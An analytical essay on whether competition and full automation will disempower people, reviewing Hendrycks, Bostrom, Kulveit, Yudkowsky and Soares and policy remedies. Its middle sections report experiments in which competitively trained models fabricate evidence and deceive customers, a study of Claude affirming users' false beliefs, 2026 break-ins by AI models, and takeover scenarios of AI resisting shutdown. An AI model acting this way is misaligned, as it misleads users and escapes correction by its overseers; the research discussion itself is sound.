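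Even obedient AI would not settle who gives the orders. Qataris are rich, but they have little say in government. In 2021 they elected 30 of the 45 members of a national council for the first time, and in 2024 they approved constitutional changes that ended those elections. They live well largely because their ruler still wants them to. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it if they could be sure it would last.

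Qatar shares its wealth with its citizens but not with the villages in Nepal that many of its workers come from. Most of humanity might be more like the villagers than the citizens. People in countries without AI companies could be left out in the same way, and unlike the villagers, neither they nor their relatives would be hired abroad.

Rentier states cannot show us what would happen if a government needed nobody, because even the most neglectful oil rulers have depended on engineers to keep the oil flowing and on guards to keep them alive. President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle with the help of soldiers. With an automated army, a ruler like him could neglect even his guards. But some autocrats also keep their people poor and uneducated because they fear that a healthier, better-educated population would demand power. A ruler whom nobody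 could overthrow would no longer have that reason for neglect, and could share a vast fortune with almost no sacrifice. Whether he did so would depend on his character and his successors'.

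## Would competition decide what AI systems aim at?

Some writers doubt that AI systems would keep obeying people or trying to help them prosper, even if developers had solved alignment. AI that looks after people has to use some of its resources on them, while AI that ignores people can put everything into growth. If the two compete for long enough, the AI that ignores people should end up with nearly all the resources. This is an extreme version of step 3 of the determinist argument, in which competition would decide what AI systems aim at as well as what the economy does.

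### Natural selection among machines

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution to AI. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI to meet all three. He predicts that firms, armies and private users will want different AI agents, that developers will build new agents from the code, data and methods of older ones, and that users will copy the agents that work best.

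Suppose some firms tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them only not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that gives it an advantage, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread further. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He also expects AI systems to evolve quickly, since an AI system could produce a modified copy in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

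Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. Let z be the share of its output that an AI system spends on people, and w the factor by which its resources grow in a year. Then

change in average z = [covariance of w and z + average of (w × Δz)] / average w,

where Δz is the difference between a system's z and its successor's. The covariance measures selection. It is negative if systems that spend more on people grow more slowly. The average of w × Δz measures drift, which occurs when successors spend less than the systems they replace.

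For example, suppose half of all AI systems spend 10% of their output on people and grow by 90% a year, while the other half spend nothing on people and double. Average spending starts at 5% of output, and selection alone reduces it to 4.87% after a year. If the successors of the systems that spend 10% also spend only 9.5%, the average falls to 4.63%, so drift lowers spending almost twice as much as selection does.

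In 2023, two years before he helped launch Mechanize, Matthew Barnett described a future in which the values of AI systems drift. In his scenario, AI takes over nearly all production within one to ten years, and people retire and hold power only in title. At first almost all the AI systems are content to work for people, although their values differ slightly from their owners'. Their surroundings and other AI systems then change those values, until the systems decide to follow different rules. People lose power or die out, perhaps within decades, even though alignment was nearly perfect at the start and no AI deceived anyone.

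Barnett gave this scenario less than an even chance, mainly because people could ask AI to predict the drift and suggest remedies. He has since written that the scenario is still his best guess at how things could go wrong, though he now objects mainly to AI taking power by force. Tests of individual models might not reveal such drift in advance. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that groups of language models behave in ways that tests of a single model miss, and that the effects change unpredictably with group size.

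The selection argument is incomplete as long as people choose which AI systems to copy. Farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years, and they are unlikely to keep breeding from a bull that attacks them. Buyers could select for obedient AI in the same way. Hendrycks recognises that useful systems spread, but points out that systems that only appear useful spread too. His conclusion therefore requires that buyers can't tell the two apart, that buyers want agents that harm other people, or that AI systems choose their own successors.

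### What might competition remove?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes a similar argument about human minds copied into computers. Such a mind might hire a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then others to put its thoughts into words and make its decisions. Minds that kept doing these things themselves would be less efficient and would lose business. Eventually the economy might contain many intelligent systems but no conscious beings. Alternatively, the workers might stay conscious but have time for nothing except work.

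Bostrom argues only that past progress gives us little reason to expect evolution to keep producing things we value. He does not predict either outcome. Others would object to his examples. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies to a similar fear of Scott Alexander's and complains that Alexander sees no moral value in minds devoted to work.

According to Bostrom, a group can be outcompeted either by losing its resources and dying out, or by keeping what it has while others grow much larger. He considers both disastrous, because even in the second, milder case machines would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who care mainly about themselves and their grandchildren might accept the milder case, which is close to relative disempowerment.

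Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* describes an economy that, like the production web, comes to trade only with itself. In its example, a company that makes car batteries replaces its staff with machines, an automated fund buys its shares, and it ends up selling batteries for trucks that supply other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

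But Alexander also gives a good reason to doubt that this would happen. The first companies sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so every supplier ultimately depends on a human customer. A steel company and a maker of mining robots could keep each other in business without any human customers, but nobody would have a reason to set up such a loop on purpose. He thinks one could arise by accident, or small errors could accumulate along a chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred companies kept 99% of its customer's aim, the last would keep only 37% of the original. In practice, customers complain or stop paying when they get the wrong thing, which corrects many errors before they accumulate.

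### Models trained to win customers

Researchers can test whether competition already changes how AI behaves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's reasons. This is a single round of the variation, selection and inheritance that Hendrycks describes.

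Training made the models more successful in most cases. In nine of ten comparisons across both the variant that predicted reasons and the simpler one, it also increased the kind of harmful content that El and Zou were measuring. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The simulated audience chose the trained model's posts over the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, up from a baseline of 50%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

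The best-known figures from the experiment are easy to misread. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The election figures combine results from different models. The percentages are also relative. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose 57%, from 9 to about 15 per 1,024 products, and this version's sales hardly improved. Deception therefore cannot explain much of that version's success.

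Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell after training. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Counting populism as misalignment is debatable, since a candidate may want a populist speech.

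Related experiments have found stronger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model, acting as prosecutor, tried to persuade another, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had to rely on a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check its claims. They trained it with a reward based mainly on how much it increased the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Against a sceptical juror, it invented about one fact per case before training and more than six afterwards.

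After training, the models were worse at identifying their own fabrications when asked directly, so some of what looks like strategic lying may be a loss of accuracy. Logical arguments were also associated with more persuasion, and the reward did not distinguish them from false ones, so the training did not reward dishonesty as such. Wei and colleagues got better results when they told the model which methods were acceptable, showed it honest examples and penalised misconduct.

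*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained only to get good deals became more deceptive without any special reward for it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let models compete for contracts and then rewrite their own strategies. When deception was allowed, one model's success rate rose from 12% to 56% after a single revision, and it deceived the client more. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace once it is common, but one revision cannot show that. The models also deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, even without permission, so competition strengthened an existing tendency.

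Together, these later experiments make it fairly clear that training for competitive success can make a model less honest, although none of them repeats El and Zou's. They are weaker evidence that competition would change what AI systems ultimately aim at, because they measured what models wrote, mostly for simulated customers who could not return a product, warn a friend or sue. They also suggest that developers can limit this dishonesty if they choose to. A determinist would reply that a firm has little reason to penalise lies that increase sales. How much reason it has depends on how often customers and courts catch the lies, which the experiments do not measure.

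### How quickly would generous AI fall behind?

In the earlier comparison of two groups of AI firms, the generous group fell behind quickly only when giving was expensive. The economy's growth rate also matters. Suppose the two groups start out equal in size and together own everything. The selfish group reinvests all its output and doubles every year, while the generous group gives 5% of its output to people and grows by 95%. After t years, the selfish group is (2/1.95)ᵗ times as large as the generous one, so it is ten times as large after about 91 years. With the earlier growth rates of 20% and 19%, reaching the same lead would take about 275 years.

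| Selfish group's growth | Share of output the generous group gives | Generous group's growth | Years until selfish group is twice as large | Years until it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 19% | 83 | 275 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 26 |
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 27 | 91 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 2.4 | 8 |
| 100%, with a 5% tax on both | Tax only | 95% | Never | Never |

Faster growth speeds up selection, but the selfish group's lead depends mainly on how much the economy grows in total. Suppose the two groups start at the same size, growth compounds continuously, and the generous group gives away a fraction f of its output. Once the selfish group has grown G-fold, it is Gᶠ times as large as the generous one. A tenfold lead therefore requires the selfish group to grow a hundredfold if f is a half, and by a factor of 10²⁰ if f is 5%.

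Growth on that scale may be impossible. The Sun produces only about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If energy use rose in step with output, the two groups would be using all of the Sun's energy before the selfish group was five times as large as the generous one. More efficient machines and energy from other stars would allow further growth, but ships cannot travel faster than light, so exponential growth could not continue for long.

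People may also not need a fixed share of output. Suppose capital doubles every year, and the generous group starts with 100 units and gives away 5 each year. It then has 195 units after one year, 385 after two and 765 after three, while the selfish group has 200, 400 and 800. The generous group always keeps at least 95% as much capital as the selfish group. Growth alone would therefore not eliminate AI that gave people a fixed and initially affordable income. People's share of the economy would shrink towards zero, but they would not become poor unless the prices of necessities rose.

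The calculation assumes that firms cannot take each other's property. Bostrom doubts this, and expects powerful agents that care nothing for people to rob the others, either openly or by influencing the laws. A group might be able to do that when it was twice as large as the others, long before it was ten times as large. Once all the available land and energy had owners, taking it from them could also become the main way to grow. The greatest danger to people may therefore be a moderate military advantage, which selection could produce within a few decades, rather than being slowly outgrown.

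### Can altruists win the same race?

Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 essay, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", that altruists can put off their spending. While there are new resources to claim, they can grow as fast as anyone else, then use their share to help others later. Once their capital has grown a thousandfold, they can give away as much as they originally owned by parting with a thousandth of it.

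This is a good reply to the claim that only selfish aims can survive, since an altruist who is waiting acts the same way as a selfish competitor. But people who have lost their jobs cannot wait a century for help. A small fixed income could keep them alive in the meantime at little cost. Waiting also works only if the altruists still care about others when the time comes to help, and can recognise that it has come. A company that promised to be generous once competition eased might never think that it had eased enough.

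In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general version of the reply, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from an argument about games such as Hex, in which players take turns claiming cells on a board. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future, people with equal resources and aligned AI could do too, and they could decide later how to use that influence. If people and their AI began with 99% of the world's resources, they could expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence.

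Christiano treats this assumption as an approximation and discusses many ways it could fail. Making an AI safe might make it slower or less capable, so people would not have an equally good strategy. People need breathable air and can be manipulated, so they are vulnerable in ways that machines are not. An AI that did not care whether anyone survived could make threats that people would be unwilling to copy. The assumption is therefore most useful for finding where people would be at a disadvantage. If these disadvantages remained small, competition would not determine whose aims prevailed.

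### Could AI keep its goals?

Both replies require AI systems to keep the aims that people gave them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022) that advanced AI could make aims much easier to preserve. A human institution changes partly because its founders die and their successors interpret its rules differently. An AI system could store exact copies of the original aims, and even of the minds that understood them, and its successors could consult these copies whenever they disagreed about what the founders wanted.

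An AI system can correct errors in its goals by comparing digital copies of them. Suppose it keeps five copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. At least three copies would have to fail in the same year for an error to survive. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the chance is about 10 × (1/1000)³, or one in 100 million. More copies would make it smaller still. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a hacker or a shared design fault could corrupt them all at once.

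Bostrom also thinks that advanced systems could prevent random copying errors, but he doubts that they could prevent every change of aim. Systems learn, add new abilities and combine with other systems, and nobody may be able to predict how the combination will behave. Banning all such changes might protect the original goals, but it would also prevent society from changing. An AI that kept an unmodified earlier version of itself to review its decisions would have more freedom to learn than under a ban, though the earlier version might not understand its successor.

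Preserving goals would stop AI systems from gradually changing their aims, which would largely address Barnett's scenario but not Hendrycks's argument. In the Price equation, perfect preservation makes Δz zero but leaves the covariance unchanged. If some AI systems were selfish from the beginning, they could preserve their goals too, and would keep growing faster than the generous ones. Bostrom makes the same point about human minds, arguing that at least some people would be willing to give up their leisure and copy themselves as many times as possible, and that those copies would eventually dominate.

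### Ending the competition

Bostrom's solution is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax systems that contributed nothing to worthwhile lives and subsidise those that did. The table's last row shows a simpler version, in which both groups pay the same 5% tax to support people, so neither gains an advantage over the other. Selection between them then stops, as long as everyone pays and the government passes the money on.

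But if only one country imposed the tax, its firms would grow more slowly than firms elsewhere, and selection would favour countries without it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals, could control evolution permanently. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance of the leading powers, or a powerful AI, and it might do little more than enforce a few basic rules.

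Bostrom also considers whether generous agents could survive a war without a singleton. Sides in a war need allies, and advanced minds might prove that they would never change sides. Some generous agents could then negotiate permanent protection in return for joining the winning side. He points out that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and that creating one peacefully would avoid the destruction and risk of a war.

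Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would be enough is too strong for the next few centuries. A country that spent 5% of its output on people would take about 83 years to fall to half the size of a rival growing by 20% a year. Bostrom answers that governments would foresee this and cut their spending in advance. Some might, but governments today often spend on things that make them slightly less competitive. His claim is more convincing if growth is extremely fast, supporting people is expensive, or countries expect to fight over resources.

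A singleton would make determinism false at the highest level, because its aims rather than competition would determine what happened. But the methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could preserve a cruel or mistaken aim as well as a good one, perhaps for millions of years.

### If alignment fails first

A singleton could also arise without anyone agreeing to it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not choose an AI's goals directly, but adjust billions of numbers until the AI performs well in training. Many different goals could produce that performance, so a superintelligent AI might have goals its developers never intended. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival, and it could take the resources people need to live. This one misaligned system would then decide the outcome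 before generous and selfish AIs could compete for long.

Alexander himself thought something like this more likely than his ascended economy. He wrote on Slate Star Codex in 2016 that superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone could build an entire economy around it. Hendrycks instead expects many AI systems to improve gradually and spread through the economy, because different users need different systems and several can work at once. Events so far fit his account better, since several companies have released models of similar ability within weeks of each other. That does not rule out a sudden lead later, especially if AI takes over most AI research.

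Present evidence doesn't justify confidence that alignment will succeed or certainty that it will end in catastrophe. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show that alignment is unreliable under pressure, but not that the models had lasting goals of their own, which Yudkowsky and Soares fear much more capable systems would have. Wei and colleagues achieved an encouraging improvement with guidance and penalties, but they worked with small models and knew which kinds of misconduct to look for. Developers might not recognise misconduct by an AI that understood its task better than they did.

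If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, competition could still explain why companies built dangerous AI before they knew how to control it, but what the AI did afterwards would depend on which goals training had happened to produce. Economic arguments about wages, taxes or the cost of supporting people would no longer matter. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any such goals to be fatal to humans, so their view is nearly as deterministic about human fate, but for a different reason.

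If a developer instead aligned an AI powerful enough to stop all its rivals, the outcome would depend on the intentions of whoever controlled it. Step 4, which says that incentives, not intentions, determine what happens to humans, would then be false. Selection would decide what AI systems aim at only if alignment worked well enough to prevent an early disaster, no single system or alliance gained control, and the competition continued until a small disadvantage became decisive.

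## Could people still change the course?

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, shares much of Barnett and colleagues' view of competition, but he objects that people can see where it is taking them and act together to change course. He accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated today. But he thinks its ability to act deliberately is growing, and that a civilisation with enough of it could choose its own path of technological development.

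The history of public health gives some support to the idea that people can become better at coordinating across countries. No institution in 1800 could have organised the eradication of smallpox, but the World Health Organization declared it complete in 1980, after a campaign that both Cold War superpowers supported. Smallpox was an easier case than AI, however, because no country gained by keeping the disease in circulation.

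AI might help people coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest investing in forecasting tools, such as betting markets that estimate what would happen if a government adopted a given policy, and in tools for collective bargaining. Kulveit describes a race between people who build this kind of technology and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. The second group has far more money. Better coordination tools would also help any group that used them, including a cartel of AI companies or a ruling party.

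Kulveit also cites "The Choice Transition", an essay that argues for almost the opposite of determinism. It claims that civilisation will very probably move from a period in which undirected forces set its course to one in which deliberate choices do. But most people might have no say in those choices, since a small group or a single AI could make them.

### Feedback that resists change

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the pessimists are determinists too. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses. He objects that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence leads to the next, and leave out feedback that resists change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in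 a warm room. As a result, people in these accounts see their own decline but do almost nothing about it.

He first argues that people act on what they believe is happening, and that their actions can make it true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Marx's theory of class conflict helped create the movements that fought over it.

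Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists. A prediction that machines will take over could therefore prompt people to prevent a takeover, or help cause one by convincing them that resistance is useless.

Beliefs have political effects when people organise. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios cannot require them to use it. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects an opposing movement of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI. That movement could grow very large if governments paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, because all recipients would have a reason to want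 AI companies to keep growing.

Jedlička also includes path dependence. His example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The winning gauge already had about seven times as much track as its rival, so Parliament mostly confirmed a result the market had nearly reached. He expects early choices about training data and safety rules to persist similarly in later AI models.

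Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and social insurance could soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control how companies use AI and what people hear about it. He therefore doubts that the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear would be global. They have a good reply: if some countries gave up some of AI's benefits to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence.

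Jedlička's last mechanism is psychological. In one experiment he cites, young children bonded with robots within days, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away, even though the robots could not speak. People who grow attached to AI may defend it. Others may feel that it limits their freedom and fight to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička offers this part as a sketch, and a child's attachment to a robot is very different from a political movement.

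Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and say that people can still intervene, but they expect resistance to weaken because it has always relied on the state and the economy needing people. Jedlička shows that the transition is likely to be less smooth than they suggest, but not that the outcome would be better. He also accepts that events might follow their account for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

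### Would conflict help?

English textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines from 1830 were more successful, although courts had 19 of them hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Labour was cheap in winter, so many farmers had gained little from the machines and gave them up without much regret. A determinist would expect both results, because the protests succeeded against machines that were of little economic benefit to many of their owners.

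The Hollywood writers and the American dockers who let employers mechanise won because employers still needed them. People will therefore probably have the most power to resist AI early on, when few have lost their jobs and most see little reason to fight. Jedlička's idea of anticipation matters most here, because people who act on a forecast can use their bargaining power before they lose it.

Conflict can also move the losses to someone else. A union that keeps AI out of one profession protects its members, but not people in other jobs or foreign workers who lose the same customers. Jedlička accepts that the results of a major conflict are unpredictable. A revolution might overthrow the owners of AI, but a failed revolt could strengthen them and delay change for decades.

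### Does one defector defeat everyone else?

Determinists can accept that people will resist and still expect them to lose. They can argue that resistance has to hold everywhere and permanently, because a single successful defection is enough to defeat it.

The strength of this reply depends on how many governments can defect. Suppose 190 countries agree to ban a technology, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that all of them keep it for fifty years is 0.999 raised to the power of 190 × 50, which is less than one in 10,000. If only six countries can break it, the chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%.

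Six is a reasonable estimate of how many countries would have to agree to restrict advanced AI. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have most of the leading AI companies and the most specialised parts of the chip industry. Other countries would find it very hard to train a leading model if these six refused to supply the chips. But if each of the six had a 1% chance of defecting each year, the agreement would have a 55% chance of lasting ten years and only a 5% chance of lasting fifty.

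These figures are based on the assumptions that governments decide independently and that a single defection ends the agreement. A government that left would still need time to build data centres and train a model, and the others could use that time to cut off its supplies or persuade it to return. But the six include the countries with the most to gain from AI, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply. So far those two have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it.

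The determinist's reply is therefore strong against a ban that every country must keep, but much weaker against limits that a few chip-producing states could enforce. Such limits would probably be temporary, but they could last long enough for people to decide who should own the machines.

### What could break the argument?

Some proposals target step 1, the claim that someone will build AI capable of full automation. Drago argues that companies cannot simply buy progress, because very few researchers can advance the field. If he is right, those researchers could slow the work by refusing to do it, without government help. But he reports that one researcher who refused a billion dollars from Meta accepted after the company added about half a billion more. Each refusal also raises what companies will pay the next person, and researchers will have less power if AI learns to do their work.

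Governments could limit computing power without relying on researchers' consciences, but they would have to license large data centres, track chips and let foreign inspectors visit. Export-control offices already do a small part of this. The rest would need new laws and more trust between the United States and China than exists now.

Drago also hopes to weaken step 2, the claim that everyone will adopt the technology. He expects automation to create what he calls a countermarket, a demand for products that undo another product's harm. Workers who feared replacement would pay for tools that kept them competitive. He proposes personal AI systems trained on their users' knowledge, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and powerful AI for narrow purposes, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

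Narrow AI looks the most useful of these for restraint. If it could discover most of the medicines that general AI would, a country that gave up general AI would lose much less. One risk of personal AI is that an employer could keep a model that had learned a worker's skills and dismiss the worker, so workers would need legal rights over what a model learned from them. Spreading AI among many small owners, as Drago wants, also conflicts with limits on computing power, because inspectors can watch a few large data centres but not millions of private computers.

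Kulveit and colleagues' proposals mainly target step 3, the claim that competition decides what the economy does. They propose requiring people to make critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. They also want AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. To enforce the first proposal, regulators would have to check that managers were making decisions themselves and not just approving whatever the AI recommended. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such rules cost, the more firms will try to evade them. They consider limits on AI's influence mostly a stopgap unless countries coordinate.

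Measurement would be easier to begin, since statistical offices could start work now without an international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and other capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Tracking these shares would not stop people from losing influence, but it could give them warning while they still had some.

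Taxes and ownership concern step 4, the claim that incentives determine what happens to people. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax, which would charge companies a percentage of their token sales. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill the use of AI models.

Under one proposed tax on AI use, cloud computing companies would check the bills. They would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If they could not, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that also failed, they would inspect the system from the inside. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would receive some of the money.

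Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show why governments might need a new tax. The most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output, is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much taxable labour income shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but only 9.5% when capital receives 90%.

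A token tax would do little to slow automation, because Irwin and colleagues would charge only final consumers. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay, because it would be using the AI to produce something else. They list models that people run on their own computers as an unsolved problem. They also limit the proposal to a period when labour's share of income has fallen but AI has not replaced labour entirely, so the tax could support people on the way to full automation, but they do not offer it as a plan for what comes afterwards.

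Broad ownership of capital could last longer, but that depends on how people hold it. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group gained control of the most valuable firms. Alaska keeps part of its oil wealth in a public fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents can't sell their share of the fund, but in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A fund that people couldn't sell and politicians couldn't easily cut would need constitutional protection, and legislators would have to create it while voters still had the power to make them do so.

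### Would people keep the ability to object?

All these remedies require people who can tell that something is wrong and persuade others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken this ability by changing culture, which for them includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art. They think of ideas as competing to spread. Until now ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly damaged a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful ideology could survive without human believers.

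Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, and their writing entered the training data of later models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the example is weaker than it seems because Sydney spread largely through people who found it interesting.

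The speed of change may matter more. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online propaganda and addictive apps, but AI could test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. Even without such harm, human culture might flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists produce remarkable work, but their cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries.

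In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI already weakens people's judgement. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

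Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies were following him. Claude more often agreed with users' existing beliefs than invented something. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

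With moderate cases and all three kinds of risk included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% both in those on society and culture and in those on health. It was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

They also looked for evidence that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. The classifications are also imprecise. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

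In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received positive ratings more often than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot explain the increase, partly because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The ratings matter for the determinist argument because companies compete for satisfied users. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them and makes their decisions, a company whose assistant encourages independent judgement could lose customers. Sharma and colleagues found only limited evidence that training already makes assistants more disempowering. They used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. This did not much change how often replies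 were disempowering.

The study does not show that people are losing the ability to object to how AI is used. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show how anyone's judgement changes over several years. Most of the harm it describes is personal rather than political. But even a smaller effect may matter in politics. Many of the unrelated mistakes that millions of voters make cancel out in an election, whereas a slight bias could push them all in the same direction if they consult the same few models.

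People could also lose the ability to change course through lack of practice. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that leave more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, officials' skills fade beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge the AI. Nobody has observed a government of this kind, so these figures are little more than guesses. The paper's proposed remedy is more useful than its simulation. It would require people to deliberate over the most important decisions, even when AI could decide faster, so that they keep the skills needed to disagree with it.

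## If full automation is coming anyway, is it right to hasten it?

Barnett and colleagues both predict and recommend full automation. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. In their view, hastening it would bring abundance sooner, along with cures for people who would otherwise die before receiving them. They also hope that AI might help end chronic pain and let people feel more joy than anyone can now.

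Even if full automation is inevitable, that alone is no reason to hasten it. Everyone will die, but nobody concludes that people should die sooner. Barnett and colleagues must also show that full automation would be good, which they address only in the last few paragraphs of their essay. And they must show that how it arrives does not depend on when. An aircraft has to land eventually, but even passengers in a hurry would rather circle while the crew frees a jammed wheel, because the delay makes the landing safer.

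Barnett and colleagues say that technology will develop in roughly the same way whatever people choose, but the history of invention gives that claim little support. Waiting could leave people better prepared, but it could also make things worse, for example if full automation then arrived during a war. Even if full automation is inevitable, then, anyone arguing for hastening it has to compare an early arrival with a late one.

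If others would soon build the same systems anyway, an engineer who joins Mechanize changes the date very little, so she deserves little credit for the cures and little blame for the lost jobs. But even a small change might matter. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so if AI did end death, getting that AI one day sooner would save about that many lives.

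### Fate and the doctor

Ancient philosophers discussed a related puzzle called the idle argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate*. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If he is fated to die, the doctor cannot save him. Calling the doctor is therefore pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that the man's fate may include both the doctor's visit and the recovery it brings about.

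Barnett and colleagues want people to act, so they do not conclude that action is pointless. But they come close to that mistake when they say that technology will follow its course "regardless of what choices we make now". Full automation can happen only if engineers build it, investors pay for it and officials allow it. A determinist can predict that enough of them will always go ahead, but predicting their choices does not show that those choices make no difference.

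Drago accuses people who think an outcome is inevitable of acting as if it were not. Marx thought the laws of history made revolution certain but wrote a pamphlet to start one. John Calvin thought God had already decided whom to save but kept preaching. Mechanize says nobody can stop automation but is trying to recruit people to bring it about.

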